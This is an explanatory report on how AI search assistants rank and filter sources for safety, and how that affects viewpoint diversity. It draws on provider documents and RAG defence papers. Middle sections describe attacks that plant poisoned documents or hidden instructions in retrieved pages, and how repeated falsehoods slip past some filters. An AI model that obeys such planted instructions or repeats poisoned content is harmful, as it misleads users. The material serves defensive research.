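# Safety-weighted ranking in AI search and the diversity of sources shown

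## How does an AI assistant choose its sources, and where do safety rules act?

Many AI assistants now search the web. They retrieve pages for a question, and a language model writes one answer from those pages, usually with citations. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot Search can do this. So can Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries shown above its list of links, and its AI Mode, a page where the user can ask follow-up questions. More than a billion people were using AI Overviews by March 2025, according to Google's paper *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025).

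Ordinary search gives the reader a ranked list of links to choose from. An AI assistant makes most of that choice for the reader, and its mistakes can do more harm because one bad page can become the whole answer. Providers therefore rank and filter in favour of sources that look authoritative, credible or harmless, and some researchers have built systems that favour sources which agree with one another. This report calls all of these practices safety-weighted ranking. The concern is that a preference strong enough to keep out quack cures will also keep out small sites, minority positions and honest disagreement among experts. Whether it does depends partly on which kind of diversity one measures and partly on where in the process the preference acts.

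### Ten sites, one view

Suppose two AI assistants are asked, "What is the normal range for liver blood tests?" The first cites ten hospital and health sites that all give the same upper limit for ALT, an enzyme that damaged liver cells leak into the blood. The second cites only two pages, a hospital page with the same limit and an article by a liver specialist who argues that the limit is too high and misses early disease.

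Source diversity is the number of different sites an assistant shows or cites and how evenly it spreads its citations among them. The ten-site answer has far more of it. The two-site answer has more viewpoint diversity because it includes more of the positions people hold on the question. Claim diversity is the number of distinct factual claims, whichever sites they come from, and which answer has more depends on what the sites say. If the hospitals also give ranges for bilirubin, albumin and four other substances, the ten-site answer contains seven claims and the two-site answer perhaps three. A rule that ranks hospitals high and individual authors low could reduce the number of positions to one while the answer still cites ten sites.

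People do ask this question. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google stopped showing an AI Overview for that exact wording in January 2026, after the Guardian found misleading information in some of Google's health summaries.

### From the question to the citations

The general technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and gives them to a language model as material for its answer. Google describes its version in its 2026 guide for website owners. Google's ordinary search ranking systems retrieve pages from the index, other software reviews the relevant information on them, and the model writes a response with links to supporting pages. The existing ranking rules therefore carry over to the AI product. Microsoft (2026), reporting under the European code on disinformation, likewise states that Bing's ranking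 algorithms apply equally to traditional results and to its generative features.

The bluntest safety rules act before any retrieval, when the provider can decide not to generate an answer. Google wants an overview to appear only where it adds something to the ordinary results and the company has high confidence in its quality. It tries to keep overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and may leave them out for breaking news. AI Mode covers many more questions but falls back on a list of links when confidence is low. It is also meant to show links and existing search features when a query suggests that someone may be about to harm themselves. Microsoft runs classifiers, models that sort text into categories, on what users type. According to Microsoft's *Bing Transparency Report* for the first half of 2025, a flag for self-harm, violence, hateful content or misleading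 information can lead Bing to withhold the AI answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search.

Withholding an AI overview does little to narrow the range of sources people see. Someone who asks about liver blood tests and gets no overview still gets the ordinary search links, however varied those are, and has to read them to find an answer.

Google also tries to withhold overviews for data voids, which are searches for which the web holds little high-quality material, so poor material can rank highly. The best-known case dates from May 2024, when AI Overviews had just reached everyone in the United States. Google later explained that hardly anyone had ever searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" and that hardly any websites dealt with the question. One that did belonged to a maker of geological software, which had republished a satirical article, and the overview linked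 to it. Other overviews repeated jokes from discussion forums, including advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

The rocks answer complied with the main sourcing rule. Google had built overviews to show only information that top web results support, and a top result did support this answer. How well the rule works therefore depends on how reliable the top results are.

Google responded with more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited its use of satire and humour, stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query where they had not helped much, and refined the triggers for health topics. It also limited user-generated content in answers that could offer misleading advice. That last change affects source diversity most directly because it disfavours a whole class of site, though it does not ban them. Google conceded in the same post that forums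 are often a great source of first-hand information, and in March 2025 it was planning to bring more user-generated content into AI Mode. Google also reported a policy violation on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an overview. That figure counts harmful, obscene or similar content, and does not measure how often overviews are wrong.

#### Several searches for one question

If the software goes ahead, it often turns the question into several related searches and runs them at the same time, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about how to fix a weedy lawn might lead to searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. For the liver question, the searches might be "ALT normal range by age and sex", "bilirubin reference range" and "what raises liver enzymes".

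The lawn searches are likely to bring in rival positions, because they lead both to gardeners who spray and to gardeners who refuse to. The liver searches only divide the subject into parts. Each adds claims, but none is aimed at finding the specialist who disputes the limit. Google says fan-out lets AI Mode display a wider and more diverse set of web pages. That may well be true of sites, but Google's March 2025 paper, website guide and help page all describe the technique without requiring that one of the searches look for an opposing view.

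The user's wording also matters. Google warns that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may get different answers. For adults who have switched on personalised recommendations, AI Mode also draws on their earlier searches and Maps activity. The only published prohibition at this stage applies to website owners, who violate Google's spam policy if they create separate pages for every possible fan-out query mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

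#### Which web the assistant searches

Retrieval depends first on which pages an assistant can access. For Google's generative features, a page must be indexed and eligible to appear in ordinary search with a snippet, and the site's settings in Search Console, Google's tool for website owners, must include it in those features. According to OpenAI's help page *Publishers and Developers*, any public website can appear in ChatGPT search, but owners who want ChatGPT to summarise their pages must let in OpenAI's crawler, OAI-SearchBot. If they block it, OpenAI may still show only the link and title of a relevant page in its Atlas browser when it learns the address elsewhere, for instance from an outside search provider. ChatGPT can also use location to find local results, including news, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*.

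Search Engine Land, a trade publication about search, reported on an outside analyst who read ChatGPT's network traffic and logged about 1,240 source records from a single paid account over two days. The records carried four labels for where a result came from. In a second dataset, one source, labelled "Labrador", was the main one for 88.1% of prompts, but 11.6% of prompts switched to a different main source when the analyst repeated them. The overlap in pages between repeated runs was 0.273 when the main source stayed the same and 0.149 when it changed. Even the higher figure is low, so a single answer is a poor sample of the sites ChatGPT uses.

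The sources ChatGPT uses also seem to depend on the user's subscription. In another analysis, Search Engine Land found that free users who switched on the "Think" option got about 75% of their results from Labrador, which it identifies as OpenAI's own index, and 3% from scraped Google results. Paying users in the comparable mode got about 75% from scraped Google results. Both modes retrieved roughly the same number of pages. If the analysis is right, a free user and a paying user who ask ChatGPT about their liver tests may get answers drawn from different sets of pages, and the paying user's set has mostly passed through Google's ranking already. A provider can therefore inherit another company's safety rules without adopting any of its own. Outsiders made these observations over short periods, and the arrangement could change at any time.

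#### Ranking, and the weight of authority

Most of the preference for established sources enters when the software ranks the retrieved pages. The search engine ranks them first, and the assistant may then rerank them by criteria beyond their match to the question, sometimes using an explicit trust score for each source. Providers describe their criteria in words.

After finding relevant pages, Google looks for signs of experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, which it calls E-E-A-T. It gives these signs "even more weight" on high-stakes topics, according to a company statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *We Use A Mix Of Factors To Determine Content That Demonstrates E-E-A-T*. These topics, which Google calls "Your Money or Your Life", are those that could significantly affect people's health, financial stability or safety, or the welfare of society.

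Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the manual for the people who score its search results, defines the category more fully and treats it as a spectrum. When to go to the emergency room is clearly a high-stakes topic, how often to replace a toothbrush may be one, and how often to wash jeans is not. One test is whether a careful person would seek out experts or highly trusted sources to prevent harm, and the liver question easily passes it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) compared the old text with the new and showed that the September 2025 edition made the category more explicit about politics by naming election and voting information.

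In the manual, Google also tells raters to give the lowest possible score to pages with harmful claims that contradict well-established expert consensus, such as the claim that lemons cure cancer. This applies to any source, including official-looking sites. Google accepts personal experience on high-stakes topics if it is trustworthy, safe and consistent with the consensus, such as a forum where people describe how they are coping with treatment for liver cancer. But it wants comparisons of the treatments, and of life expectancy under each, to come from experts.

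Google's manual includes exemptions. Raters should not treat a claim as harmfully misleading if it is reasonably debatable and has no single established answer, such as a claim about the relative effectiveness of different healthcare systems. They also should not give a page the lowest score just because it is one-sided or polarising. In the manual's introduction, Google says that searches involving many perspectives need results that reflect the "natural diversity" of points of view.

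The written rules therefore protect the specialist who disputes the ALT limit. But a rater who may have no medical training must judge, in the time the task allows, whether the specialist is contradicting a consensus or taking part in a debate. That judgment is easy for claims about lemons and cancer, but hard in the cases where viewpoint diversity matters most.

*Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 16,000 contract raters use the manual. Their scores provide data for testing and training the rankings, but no single score changes a page's position. Google's John Mueller said in May 2026 that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking", and Search Engine Roundtable replied that they are still a guide to the pages Google wants to rank. Both statements can be true because the consensus rule affects ranking indirectly, through thousands of examples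 of what a good result looks like. Nobody outside Google can say how much the rule affects the final rankings.

Microsoft is more open about the order of its criteria. Its *How Bing delivers search results* (2025) puts relevance first, followed by quality and credibility, user engagement, freshness, location and language, and page load time. Credibility depends partly on reputation, which Bing judges by the kinds of site that link to a page, so a well-known news site outranks a new blog on that measure. Bing also considers whether a site exists to harm or insult people, whether it separates fact from opinion, and whether its reporting is first-hand. A first-hand account on a personal blog can have more authority than an unsourced article. Fact-checkers, news publishers and other outside organisations also give Bing indicators of trustworthiness.

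Two of Bing's principles can conflict. When there are "multiple credible perspectives", Microsoft tries to display them in informative ways. But Bing also assumes that users want high-authority results unless they clearly intend to find something else. Because the first principle covers only credible perspectives, it may not apply to a position that the credibility score has already pushed far down the ranking.

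#### Writing the answer and showing the links

The model works from the pages it receives. Under Google's rule, an overview should show only information that high-quality web results support. For high-stakes topics, Google sets "an even higher bar" for reliable and trustworthy sources. When training AI Mode, Google rewards the model for statements that are more likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material supports.

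Google also designed AI Mode to use an objective, neutral tone on disputed topics and to avoid responses that a reader could see as taking a side. Google admits this can fail in two ways. If the vast majority of material on the web represents one view, the answer may reflect that imbalance. And when a user asks for a comparison, the effort to be neutral may lead the model to equate things that are not equivalent.

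The rules about support and neutrality leave a gap when combined. A neutral answer about the ALT limit requires both positions, and the support rule requires a good page behind each. If the specialist's article ranked too low for the model to receive it, the model can report only the other position, and it can do so in neutral language without breaking any rule. Google leaves it to the user to ask another question or go to ordinary search. Its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* suggests asking several versions of a question and "asking for different opinions", which mainly helps users who already suspect that there is another opinion.

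Finally, the assistant displays its citations. Google says its links lead to pages that support the information in the response, and Microsoft gives references so that users can verify it. These links help users check what the answer contains, but they are much less useful for finding what it omits, because a page that contradicts the answer does not support it and so has no obvious place among them. Google also promises a notice about seeking expert advice for many high-stakes questions. Gregory found in a Guardian investigation, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, that users first saw the medical advice without such a warning.

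### Harm, falsehood and planted pages

Providers favour established sites for at least three reasons, which their documents tend to lump together as "quality and safety".

Some safety rules protect the person who is searching. Microsoft Bing's *Keeping Trusted Content Visible in an AI-Powered Search World* explains that Bing looks for signs of risk in the query itself. For subjects such as self-harm, domestic abuse and medical emergencies, it places a notice at the top of the page with links to verified hotlines and support organisations in the user's country, and it ranks authoritative resources above others. The narrower range of sources is intentional, because someone in a crisis needs one correct telephone number rather than a range of views about it.

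Preventing misinformation is a different task because it depends on what a page claims. The consensus rule in Google's manual and the fact-checks that Bing takes in both serve this purpose. This task poses the greatest risk to viewpoint diversity, since someone has to decide which minority claims are false and which are merely unpopular.

The remaining aim is to resist planted documents, which are pages published so that a search engine or an assistant will pick them up and repeat them. Google applies its anti-spam systems to overviews, has added measures specific to them, and discourages website owners from seeking "inauthentic" mentions of themselves around the web. Microsoft says that bad actors exploit data voids to make poor material appear in search results. It keeps the pages in its index but adjusts the ranking so that people don't come across such material unless they ask for it.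 A defence of this kind can be based on who links to a page and how its owner behaves, rather than on what the page claims. Established sites do well under such a defence because a long record of links is hard to fake.

A patient's new blog about living with liver disease may be harmless, accurate and genuine, but have almost no links to it yet. Checks for dangerous content and factual errors give no reason to demote it, but a reputation score built to resist planted pages probably will. The specialist's article may have plenty of links but make a claim that a rater mistakes for a breach of consensus. When either page is missing from an answer, an outsider can't tell why. Microsoft itself has difficulty separating such cases, and states that it cannot feasibly distinguish ordinary spam tactics from the same tactics used for disinformation.

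### What the providers do not disclose

Neither Google nor Microsoft gives the weights in these documents. Google says it applies "even more weight" for high-stakes topics, but not how much more. Microsoft lists its criteria in "general order of importance", and says their relative importance may vary by search and change over time. In its March 2025 paper, Google also doesn't say how much confidence an overview needs, which topics it counts as highly sensitive, how many pages reach the model, or how much higher the higher bar is.

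It is sometimes unclear which features the written policies cover. Google says that AI Overviews follow its general content policies for search. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, an assessment of Google's AI features on children's accounts in mid-2026, found that neither those policies nor Google's family safety guidance mentions AI Overviews or AI Mode.

Microsoft tracks how accurately its classifiers flag queries, including how often they block too little or too much, but publishes none of these figures in its transparency report. There is a fair case for keeping weights secret, because people who plant pages would study them closely, but the case for keeping error rates secret is much weaker. A spammer could do very little with the rate of over-blocking, while others could use it to judge how often a safety rule withholds a legitimate answer.

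## How do reliability weights and agreement filters work, and what do they discard?

Google and Microsoft keep their ranking weights private, but academic researchers publish theirs, so anyone can apply a published method by hand to a few documents and see which ones remain. Some of these methods use reliability weights, which multiply a document's score or vote by a number representing how much to trust its source. Others use agreement filters, which drop documents that contradict the rest. All of them are research prototypes, so they show how such rules affect a set of documents, not what any provider is running.

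### A fixed weight for each type of source

A source prior is a number, fixed in advance, for how far to trust a site or a type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested one on a collection of 120 health documents. For each question, their software finds the 15 documents closest to it in meaning and gives each a similarity score, with 1 for a perfect match. It then reranks them by a simple product and keeps the top five:

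score = similarity × weight

Peer-reviewed studies have a weight of 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, reports by organisations 0.70, blogs 0.50, user posts 0.40, sources of unknown type 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30. The researchers set these values by hand and do not claim they are the best.

Suppose a search finds the six documents below.

| Document | Similarity | Weight | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
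|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 1 | 6 |
| Blog | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.390 | 2 | 5 |
| Government page A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.630 | 3 | 1 |
| Government page B | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.612 | 4 | 3 |
| Study | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.627 | 5 | 2 |
| News report | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.480 | 6 | 4 |

If the assistant reads only the top three results, ranking by similarity gives it a forum post, a blog and a government page, which are three types of source. The weights move the forum post from first to last, and the top three become two government pages and a study, which are two types.

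Even a forum post that matched the query perfectly would score only 0.40, because similarity cannot exceed 1. A government page reaches that score with a similarity of 0.444 (0.40 ÷ 0.90), so any government page above that level outranks every possible forum post, including one that answers the exact question. To outrank every possible blog post, a government page needs a similarity above 0.556. The formula does not ban forums or blogs, but the weights in effect exclude them wherever there are enough moderately relevant government pages to fill the list. An optional step raises the weight of documents that are close in meaning to trusted ones, but it made little difference in this collection.

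The weights also depend on where an author publishes. The liver specialist who disputes the ALT limit gets 0.95 for the argument in a journal and 0.50 for the same argument on a blog. Peer review justifies some difference, but the software assigns these weights without analyzing the content of either version.

#### What the weights achieved

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon wrote ten questions on five medical topics and marked which documents were on topic, regardless of source. The share of on-topic documents in the top five (precision at five) rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or from 24 documents out of 50 to 36. A weight that depends only on the type of source can improve topical relevance only if the favoured types supply most of the on-topic documents. They evidently did here, but they might not for a question such as what a liver biopsy feels like, which patients on a forum may answer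 best.

Protection against false material improved much less. The researchers added ten documents with misleading or false medical claims and labelled them all as user posts or AI-generated text, so all ten had low weights. Their share of the top five results fell only from 0.32 to 0.28 (from 16 of 50 documents to 14). It fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that in the last two cases the weights pushed out harmless documents from low-trust sources and planted ones moved up. If so, the results for those questions lost some range without becoming safer. The researchers also point out that a planted document with a trusted label would escape the penalty.

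In a comparison on four of the questions, a gap of 0.25 between the highest and lowest weights raised precision from 0.50 to 0.55, which is one more relevant document out of 20. A gap of 0.65, as in the main experiment, raised it to 0.80. In this very small comparison, gentler weights gave little benefit, and most of the gain required the wide gap that also shuts out forum posts.

In a further run, the software adjusted the weights after each question, raising them for source types that had supplied relevant documents. It judged relevance from an answer key rather than feedback from real users. The weight for government pages rose from 0.90 to 0.995. The weights for blogs, user posts and AI-generated text did not change, because the rule adjusts only types that reach the top five, and none of these did in ten questions. (The run presumably left out the planted documents, some of which reached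 the top five in the other test.) The level at which a government page beats every forum post fell from 0.444 to 0.402. A system that learns this way can make its initial weights permanent for source types that never reach the top results.

### Weighted votes

A fixed prior treats all blogs alike. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate a separate reliability for each source instead. Their system, RA-RAG, keeps each source's documents apart and has a language model answer the question from one source at a time. If a source's documents do not support the answer, the software replaces it with "I don't know". It groups answers that mean the same thing, and then the sources vote:

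winning answer = arg max over u of Σᵢ vᵢ · 1(yᵢ = u)

Here yᵢ is the answer from source i and vᵢ is that source's weight. The term 1(yᵢ = u) equals one if the source gave answer u and zero otherwise. For each possible answer, the software adds up the weights of the sources that gave it, then selects the answer with the largest total.

A weighted vote can pick the correct answer even when only one source gives it. One test question asked when season eight of the television series *Shameless* would return. Of six sources, two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three gave no answer. An unweighted vote picks 2018, which is wrong. The weighted vote picked 2017 because the source for that date had an estimated reliability of 0.89, while the two for 2018 had 0.26 and 0.32.

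The weights come from earlier votes of the same kind. Before anyone uses the system, the software turns claims in the documents into test questions, such as "What causes COVID-19?". It gives every source a starting weight of 1, takes a vote on each question and treats the winning answer as true. A source's reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the winners, excluding questions it had no answer for. The software then sets a new weight, v = N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeats the vote until the weights settle. No person checks the facts, which makes the method inexpensive but also means that "reliability" here measures agreement with the other sources.

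In some conditions, agreement among sources is a very good guide to their reliability. In the harshest test, each of nine sources was correct either 90% or 10% of the time. With seven of the nine unreliable, an unweighted vote got 32.7% of the questions right and RA-RAG got 55.8%, the same as a vote that used the true reliabilities. The seven unreliable sources did not take over the vote that sets the weights because they seldom agreed on the same falsehood, while truthful sources always agreed with each other. Hwang and colleagues generated each source independently and, whenever a source was to be wrong, gave it one of nine false answers at random.

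The method also did well on real claims. Hwang and colleagues checked statements by two politicians and an account on X against Google News results. The estimated reliabilities were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, against true values of 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738. These were mostly public claims with plenty of coverage. The researchers say the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, which have few other references. A dispute among liver specialists about ALT is probably one of these topics.

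RA-RAG discards most of its sources before the final vote. To save computing, it starts with the most reliable source, works down the list and stops once it has four relevant answers. With 1,000 sources, it consulted fewer than nine per question on average, and accuracy fell only from 0.780 to 0.768. That is a very good tradeoff for a question with one right answer. On a contested question, the vote would leave out about 990 sources and count only the few that had agreed most with the others in the past.

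### When many pages copy one report

When sources answer a yes-or-no question, the best possible vote weights each source by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the source is right. This assumes that the sources err independently and that both answers are equally likely at the outset. Each source that answers yes multiplies the odds of yes by its own p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the sources' log-odds can be added as weights in a vote.

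A source that is right 90% of the time has a factor of 9, and one that is right 60% of the time has a factor of 1.5. If five of the weaker sources agree, their combined factor is about 7.6, so the single strong source should outweigh them. Six have a combined factor of 11.4 and should outweigh the strong source. If the weights were simply the probabilities, two weak sources would be enough, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 0.9. RA-RAG's weights also rise linearly with reliability. Linear weights are easier to defend on questions with many possible wrong answers, where independent sources rarely make the same mistake and agreement between even mediocre ones is strong evidence.

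Both kinds of weight fail when sources copy. Suppose the six weak sites all rewrote the same press release. They are then right or wrong together, so their combined factor is 1.5 instead of 11.4. The strong source should win at odds of 6 to 1, but the vote still counts the six sites separately, so the press release's claim wins.

Copying can also reverse the reliability estimates. In a hypothetical set of nine sources, six republish a news agency that is right 60% of the time, and the other three do their own reporting and are right 90% of the time. RA-RAG gives every source the same weight in the first round, so the six copies win every vote and the agency's version is treated as true. Each copy therefore gets a reliability estimate of 1.00. If an independent source never makes the same mistake as the agency, it matches the winning answer only when both are right, which happens 54% of the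 time. The new weights are 8 for each copy and 3.86 for each independent source. Repeating the vote cannot correct this, because the copies now win by a larger margin.

This can happen even when every source is honest. A hospital can reasonably repeat a sound guideline on its website, but its page adds very little evidence beyond the guideline itself. If ten hospitals take their ALT limit from the same document, a method that counts pages will treat one judgement as ten.

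### The largest group that agrees

Agreement filters go further than votes because they remove the losing documents before the model writes. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, built theirs to protect search assistants against planted documents. It works in four steps:

1. The language model answers the question from each document separately, and the software sets aside any document that yields "I don't know".
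2. A second model, trained to judge whether one statement contradicts another, compares every pair of answers. Where it finds a contradiction, the software draws a line between the two documents. The result is a contradiction graph.
3. The software looks for the largest group of documents with no line between any two of them.
4. If several groups are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked documents. The language model then writes the final answer from that group alone.

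With 20 documents there are about a million possible groups, and a computer can check them all in milliseconds.

The main guarantee requires that planted documents make up no more than a fifth of the total and that the contradiction checker's error rates are low enough. The chosen group then contains no planted document with probability at least 1 − e^(−O(k)), where k is the number of documents, so the risk shrinks exponentially as the list gets longer.

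Shen and colleagues also prove a version for a checker that never errs. Suppose fewer than half of the documents are planted. The harmless documents all agree with each other, so they form a group that contains more than half of the total. A planted document contradicts every harmless one, so any agreeing group that includes it contains only planted documents and is smaller. The largest agreeing group is therefore exactly the set of harmless documents.

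The filter also worked well in experiments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, with ten documents per question. In the attack columns, one document contained hidden instructions to the model. RobustRAG is an earlier defence that combines keywords from separate answers.

| Model | Method | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked tenth |
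|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No defence | 56.2 | 40.0 | 13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG | 46.4 | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 60.0 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | No defence | 58.4 | 37.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RobustRAG | 51.4 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B | ReliabilityRAG | 60.2 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
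| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

ReliabilityRAG worked as a defence for factual questions. Under attack, it kept most of its accuracy, while the undefended systems often lost half of theirs or more. Without an attack, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by less than one percentage point and slightly improved that of the other two models. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may resist planted instructions better without a filter.

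For longer lists, Shen and colleagues use a version that reads a sample. It draws two documents at a time from a list of 50, 20 times, and each rank is 10% less likely to be drawn than the rank above it. By that formula, a document at rank 50, whether honest or planted, has about a 2% chance of being read at all. A planted document ended up in the chosen set for 0.8% of questions when it ranked 50th, compared with 61.4% when it ranked first.

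### Six against four

Retrieved documents can disagree even when none has been planted to mislead. For example, a search on whether the usual upper limit for ALT is low enough to catch early liver disease might return ten documents, of which six say it is and four say it isn't.

The checker finds that every yes contradicts every no, so the software draws 24 lines, all between the two sides. The largest group without a line between its members is the six documents that answer yes. The software discards the other four before the language model starts to write. The model can then cite six different sites, all faithfully, and the reader will see no sign of a dispute. The software would discard the four even if they held the top four places, because it puts group size ahead of rank.

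If one document changes sides, the split is five against five, and the filter keeps the side with the top-ranked document and discards the other five documents. If the top two documents are on opposite sides and swap places, the answer changes from yes to no, although the ten documents are the same. A planted page could also tip an even split by supporting one side. With three incompatible positions, held by four, three and three documents, the filter keeps four and drops six, so the group that Shen and colleagues call a "consistent majority" is a minority in that case.

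The filter's main guarantee assumes that harmless documents agree, and that assumption fails in the six-against-four case. The mathematics counts a contradiction between two harmless documents as a mistake by the checker, and with ten harmless documents the guarantee requires a rate of such mistakes below 5%. Here the checker judges every pair correctly, yet 24 of the 45 pairs (53%) contradict each other. The chosen group still contains no planted documents, since there were none, but the filter is no longer guaranteed to keep the harmless ones.

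The result is harder to defend if some documents copy the same source. The six documents that answer yes might all repeat one guideline, while the four that answer no might be separate studies. The graph has one point for each document and cannot show that several share an origin.

Some of the minority position may still get through. Shen and colleagues found that their checker seldom flags a contradiction between an answer that offers two possibilities and an answer that gives only one of them. The winning group could therefore include a news article that reports the dispute, and with it the minority view, but not an article that argues for that view.

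Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method presumes a coherent majority, which questions with several valid viewpoints may not have. They write that the algorithm would then favour the view that the highest-ranked documents support. That is true of a tie, but in a six-against-four split the published algorithm favours the larger side regardless of rank. They suggest that a future version could detect several highly ranked groups tied for the largest size, and then summarise each perspective or ask the user a clarifying question. Read literally, this would catch a five-against-five split but miss six against four, where only one group is the largest.

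### Filters that remove the odd one out

*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) filters documents by their influence on the answer instead of by contradiction. The language model answers once from all five retrieved documents, then five more times with a different document left out each time. A document scores highly if removing it changes the answer a lot or makes the model more certain. The filter then discards the highest-scoring document.

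In the main test, retrieval returned a planted document for 69 questions. The false claims succeeded on seven of these without a defence and on none with the filter. The numbers are small, but the idea is reasonable because a planted document can only do harm by changing the answer, and the filter measures that change directly.

A genuine dissenting document also changes the answer. Suppose the model has four hospital pages and one article by the specialist. Removing one hospital page changes almost nothing, because the other three give the same limit. But without the specialist's article, the answer changes from "doctors disagree about the limit" to a plain statement of the limit, so the article is likely to have the highest score. Kumar and colleagues admit that the filter can flag "benign but opinionated" documents, especially when a question is ambiguous or the facts are disputed, and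 that it can remove the most informative passage. They recommend it mainly for factual questions with roughly one answer.

They also report the opposite failure, in which several planted documents repeat the same falsehood, so leaving out any one of them changes little and the filter misses them all. Repetition protects a false claim, as copying does in a vote, while the filter may discard a true claim that appears in only one document.

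Some filters also compare documents with the language model's own knowledge. In *SeCon-RAG* (2025), Si, Zhu and colleagues use the model to check whether each document fits the question, agrees with the other documents and is compatible with the model's existing knowledge. The system answers only from documents that pass. When the researchers removed this stage in a heavily poisoned test, the attack success rate rose from 8% to 56%. But people search the web partly to find information a model lacks. A document that correctly reports a newly lowered ALT limit would conflict with older pages and with the model's training, so the filter might not distinguish it from a false one.

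*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves more room for disagreement at first. The system takes a candidate answer from each document and runs a new search for each candidate. For the ALT question, one of those searches would look for evidence that the limit is too high. Query fan-out, as Google describes it, does not require such a search. Later steps narrow the material. The new searches exclude the documents that supplied the candidates, so the specialist's article can lead to a search but cannot serve as evidence in it. The language model then filters out conflicting and unsupported claims before it writes one final answer.

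### Tests with one right answer

The experiments on agreement and reliability use questions for which the researchers have a correct answer. Hwang and colleagues left out open-ended questions, such as a request to describe the uses of forests, because these often have no definitive answer. Wei and colleagues count an attack as successful if it replaces the correct answer with a chosen false one. ReliabilityRAG's tests do include 50 biographies, but GPT-4o scored each one against a single reference text, which it had also written, using the person's Wikipedia page.

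Such tests measure resistance to false material well, but they cannot measure lost viewpoints because they contain no questions on which both positions deserve a place in the answer. When a filter drops the minority position on a question with one right answer, the score falls only if the minority is right. Precision at five also misses lost viewpoints because it counts on-topic documents, so five government pages that repeat the same ALT limit would get a perfect score.

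The six-against-four example shows what ReliabilityRAG must do when ten answers split cleanly into two sides, but not how often real searches produce such a split. Researchers could find out by running contested questions through the filters and counting the positions before and after filtering. None of the accuracy figures above comes from such a test.

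## How is the diversity of sources measured?

Auditors cannot tell from accuracy scores whether a ranking rule has removed a viewpoint, so they have to measure diversity itself. Most of their formulas come from economics, which uses them to measure income inequality and market concentration, and from ecology, which uses them to measure the mix of species in a habitat. To apply the ecological formulas, auditors treat each website as a species and each citation as one animal of that species.

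### Four sites with unequal shares

Suppose an assistant's answers about liver blood tests contain 100 citations, 70 to one large hospital's site and 10 to each of three other sites. The sites' shares of the citations are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

The simplest measure is the number of distinct sites, m, which is 4. *Auditing Source Diversity Bias in Video Search Results Using Virtual Agents* (Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa, 2021) compared five search engines by counting the distinct sites among the first ten videos for each query. The count is easy to understand, but it would still be 4 if the hospital had 97 of the 100 citations. It also depends on what counts as a site. If each domain counts as one site, YouTube is a single site however many channels the videos come from, and so is PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers from thousands of journals.

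The Gini index measures how unequal the shares are:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| ÷ 2m

Here pᵢ is the share of site i. The formula adds up the differences between all pairs of shares and scales the total from 0, when shares are equal, to almost 1, when one site out of many gets nearly everything. In the example, only the pairs that include the hospital differ, each by 0.6. Counting each pair in both directions gives six such pairs, so G = 3.6 ÷ 8 = 0.45. The index does not depend on the number of sites, so four equally cited sites and 400 equally cited sites both score 0.

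The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use for market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = Σᵢ pᵢ² = 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52

The sum of the squared shares is the probability that two citations picked at random go to the same site. Squaring makes the largest site dominate the result, and the three small sites together contribute only 0.03.

Entropy measures how uncertain one would be about the site behind a randomly chosen citation:

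H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ = 0.94

Entropy takes account of every site, but its scale is logarithmic and therefore easy to misread. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, gives the example of two communities with eight and sixteen equally common species. Most people would call the second twice as diverse, yet its entropy in bits is 4 against 3. Taking the exponential removes the problem and gives the Hill-Shannon diversity:

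D = e^H = e^0.94 = 2.56

The assistant's citations are as diverse as if it had spread them evenly over 2.56 sites (D = 2.56). If every site split into two equal halves, D would double, as a measure of diversity should.

Hill-Shannon diversity belongs to a family of "effective numbers" with one adjustable setting, q:

D_q = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

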